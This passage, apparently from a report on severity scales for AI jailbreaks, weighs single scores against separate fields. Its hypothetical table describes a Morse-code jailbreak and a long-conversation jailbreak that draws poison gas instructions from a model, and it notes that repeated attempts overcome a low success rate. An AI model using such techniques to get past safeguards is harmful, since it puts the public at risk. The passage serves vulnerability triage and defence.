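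No published study appears to have tested whether two people independently give the same flaw the same AIVSS, CORTEX, JEF or CJS score. Muhammad and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of ten groups, and the standard deviation of prompt injection's score was only about 0.012. But they chose how much each input could vary, so the result shows how the formula responds to small changes, not whether two people would choose similar inputs. JEF's automatic checks should give the same result each time for the same answer, but two testers who try different models can still get different scores.

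A test of agreement between scorers should compare their separate answers as well as their final scores. On the worst flaws, scorers can seem to agree only because the AIVSS formula leaves little room for their final scores to differ. Suppose two scorers' AIVSS factor totals differ by 2.0 for a flaw with a proof of concept and no defences. Their final scores differ by about 0.9 if the base score is 5.3, but by only about 0.1 if it is 9.3.

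Whoever runs a severity scale may have an interest in its results. Resilient Cyber argues that AI companies shouldn't control the scale that rates jailbreaks of their own models, and suggests that OWASP's project host it. The article's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern is reasonable.

### One number or separate fields

A single severity score lets someone sort 500 reports quickly and lets a manager see whether this year's flaws are worse than last year's. It also fits existing security software, which already has a place for a score from 0 to 10. People who have only separate fields still need to decide which report to read first, and they may weigh the fields differently each time. A published formula at least applies the same weights to every report.

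But the number may not show what the person fixing the flaw needs to know. Suppose Tern 2's developer adapts CORTEX to individual flaws, rates likelihood by success rate, and receives two reports.

| | Morse code | Long conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens | Tern 2 writes insults if the request is in Morse code | Tern 2 gives poison gas instructions after fifty messages |
| Likelihood × impact | 5 × 1 | 1 × 5 |
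| CORTEX score | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Success rate | 95 of 100 trials | 2 of 100 trials |
| Reach | Tern 2 only | Tern 2 and four other companies' models |
| Ease of repair | Decode Morse before the safety filter: one day | Retrain the model: months, with no certain result |

The scores are identical, but the developer should handle the reports differently. An engineer can fix the Morse code flaw tomorrow. For the other flaw, the developer should warn the other four companies, watch for conversations about poison gas and start planning the retraining. The low success rate offers little protection, because a program needs only 149 conversations for a 95% chance of getting the instructions.

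A database can store harm, success rate, reach and ease of repair separately and still calculate a single score for sorting, as CVSS does from its vector. If the formula later changes, the database can recalculate every score without anyone rereading the reports. Users can also choose their own order. A regulator might sort by harm, while a developer might look for serious flaws that are easy to repair.

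Separate fields take more work to fill in, and reporters can't fill in all of them. The researcher who tested the poem knows its success rate on Tern 2, but only the developer can estimate how long a repair would take. The repair estimate will often be missing at first, and the database should leave it out of the sorting score until the developer replies, because a guess would change the flaw's place in the queue without adding information.
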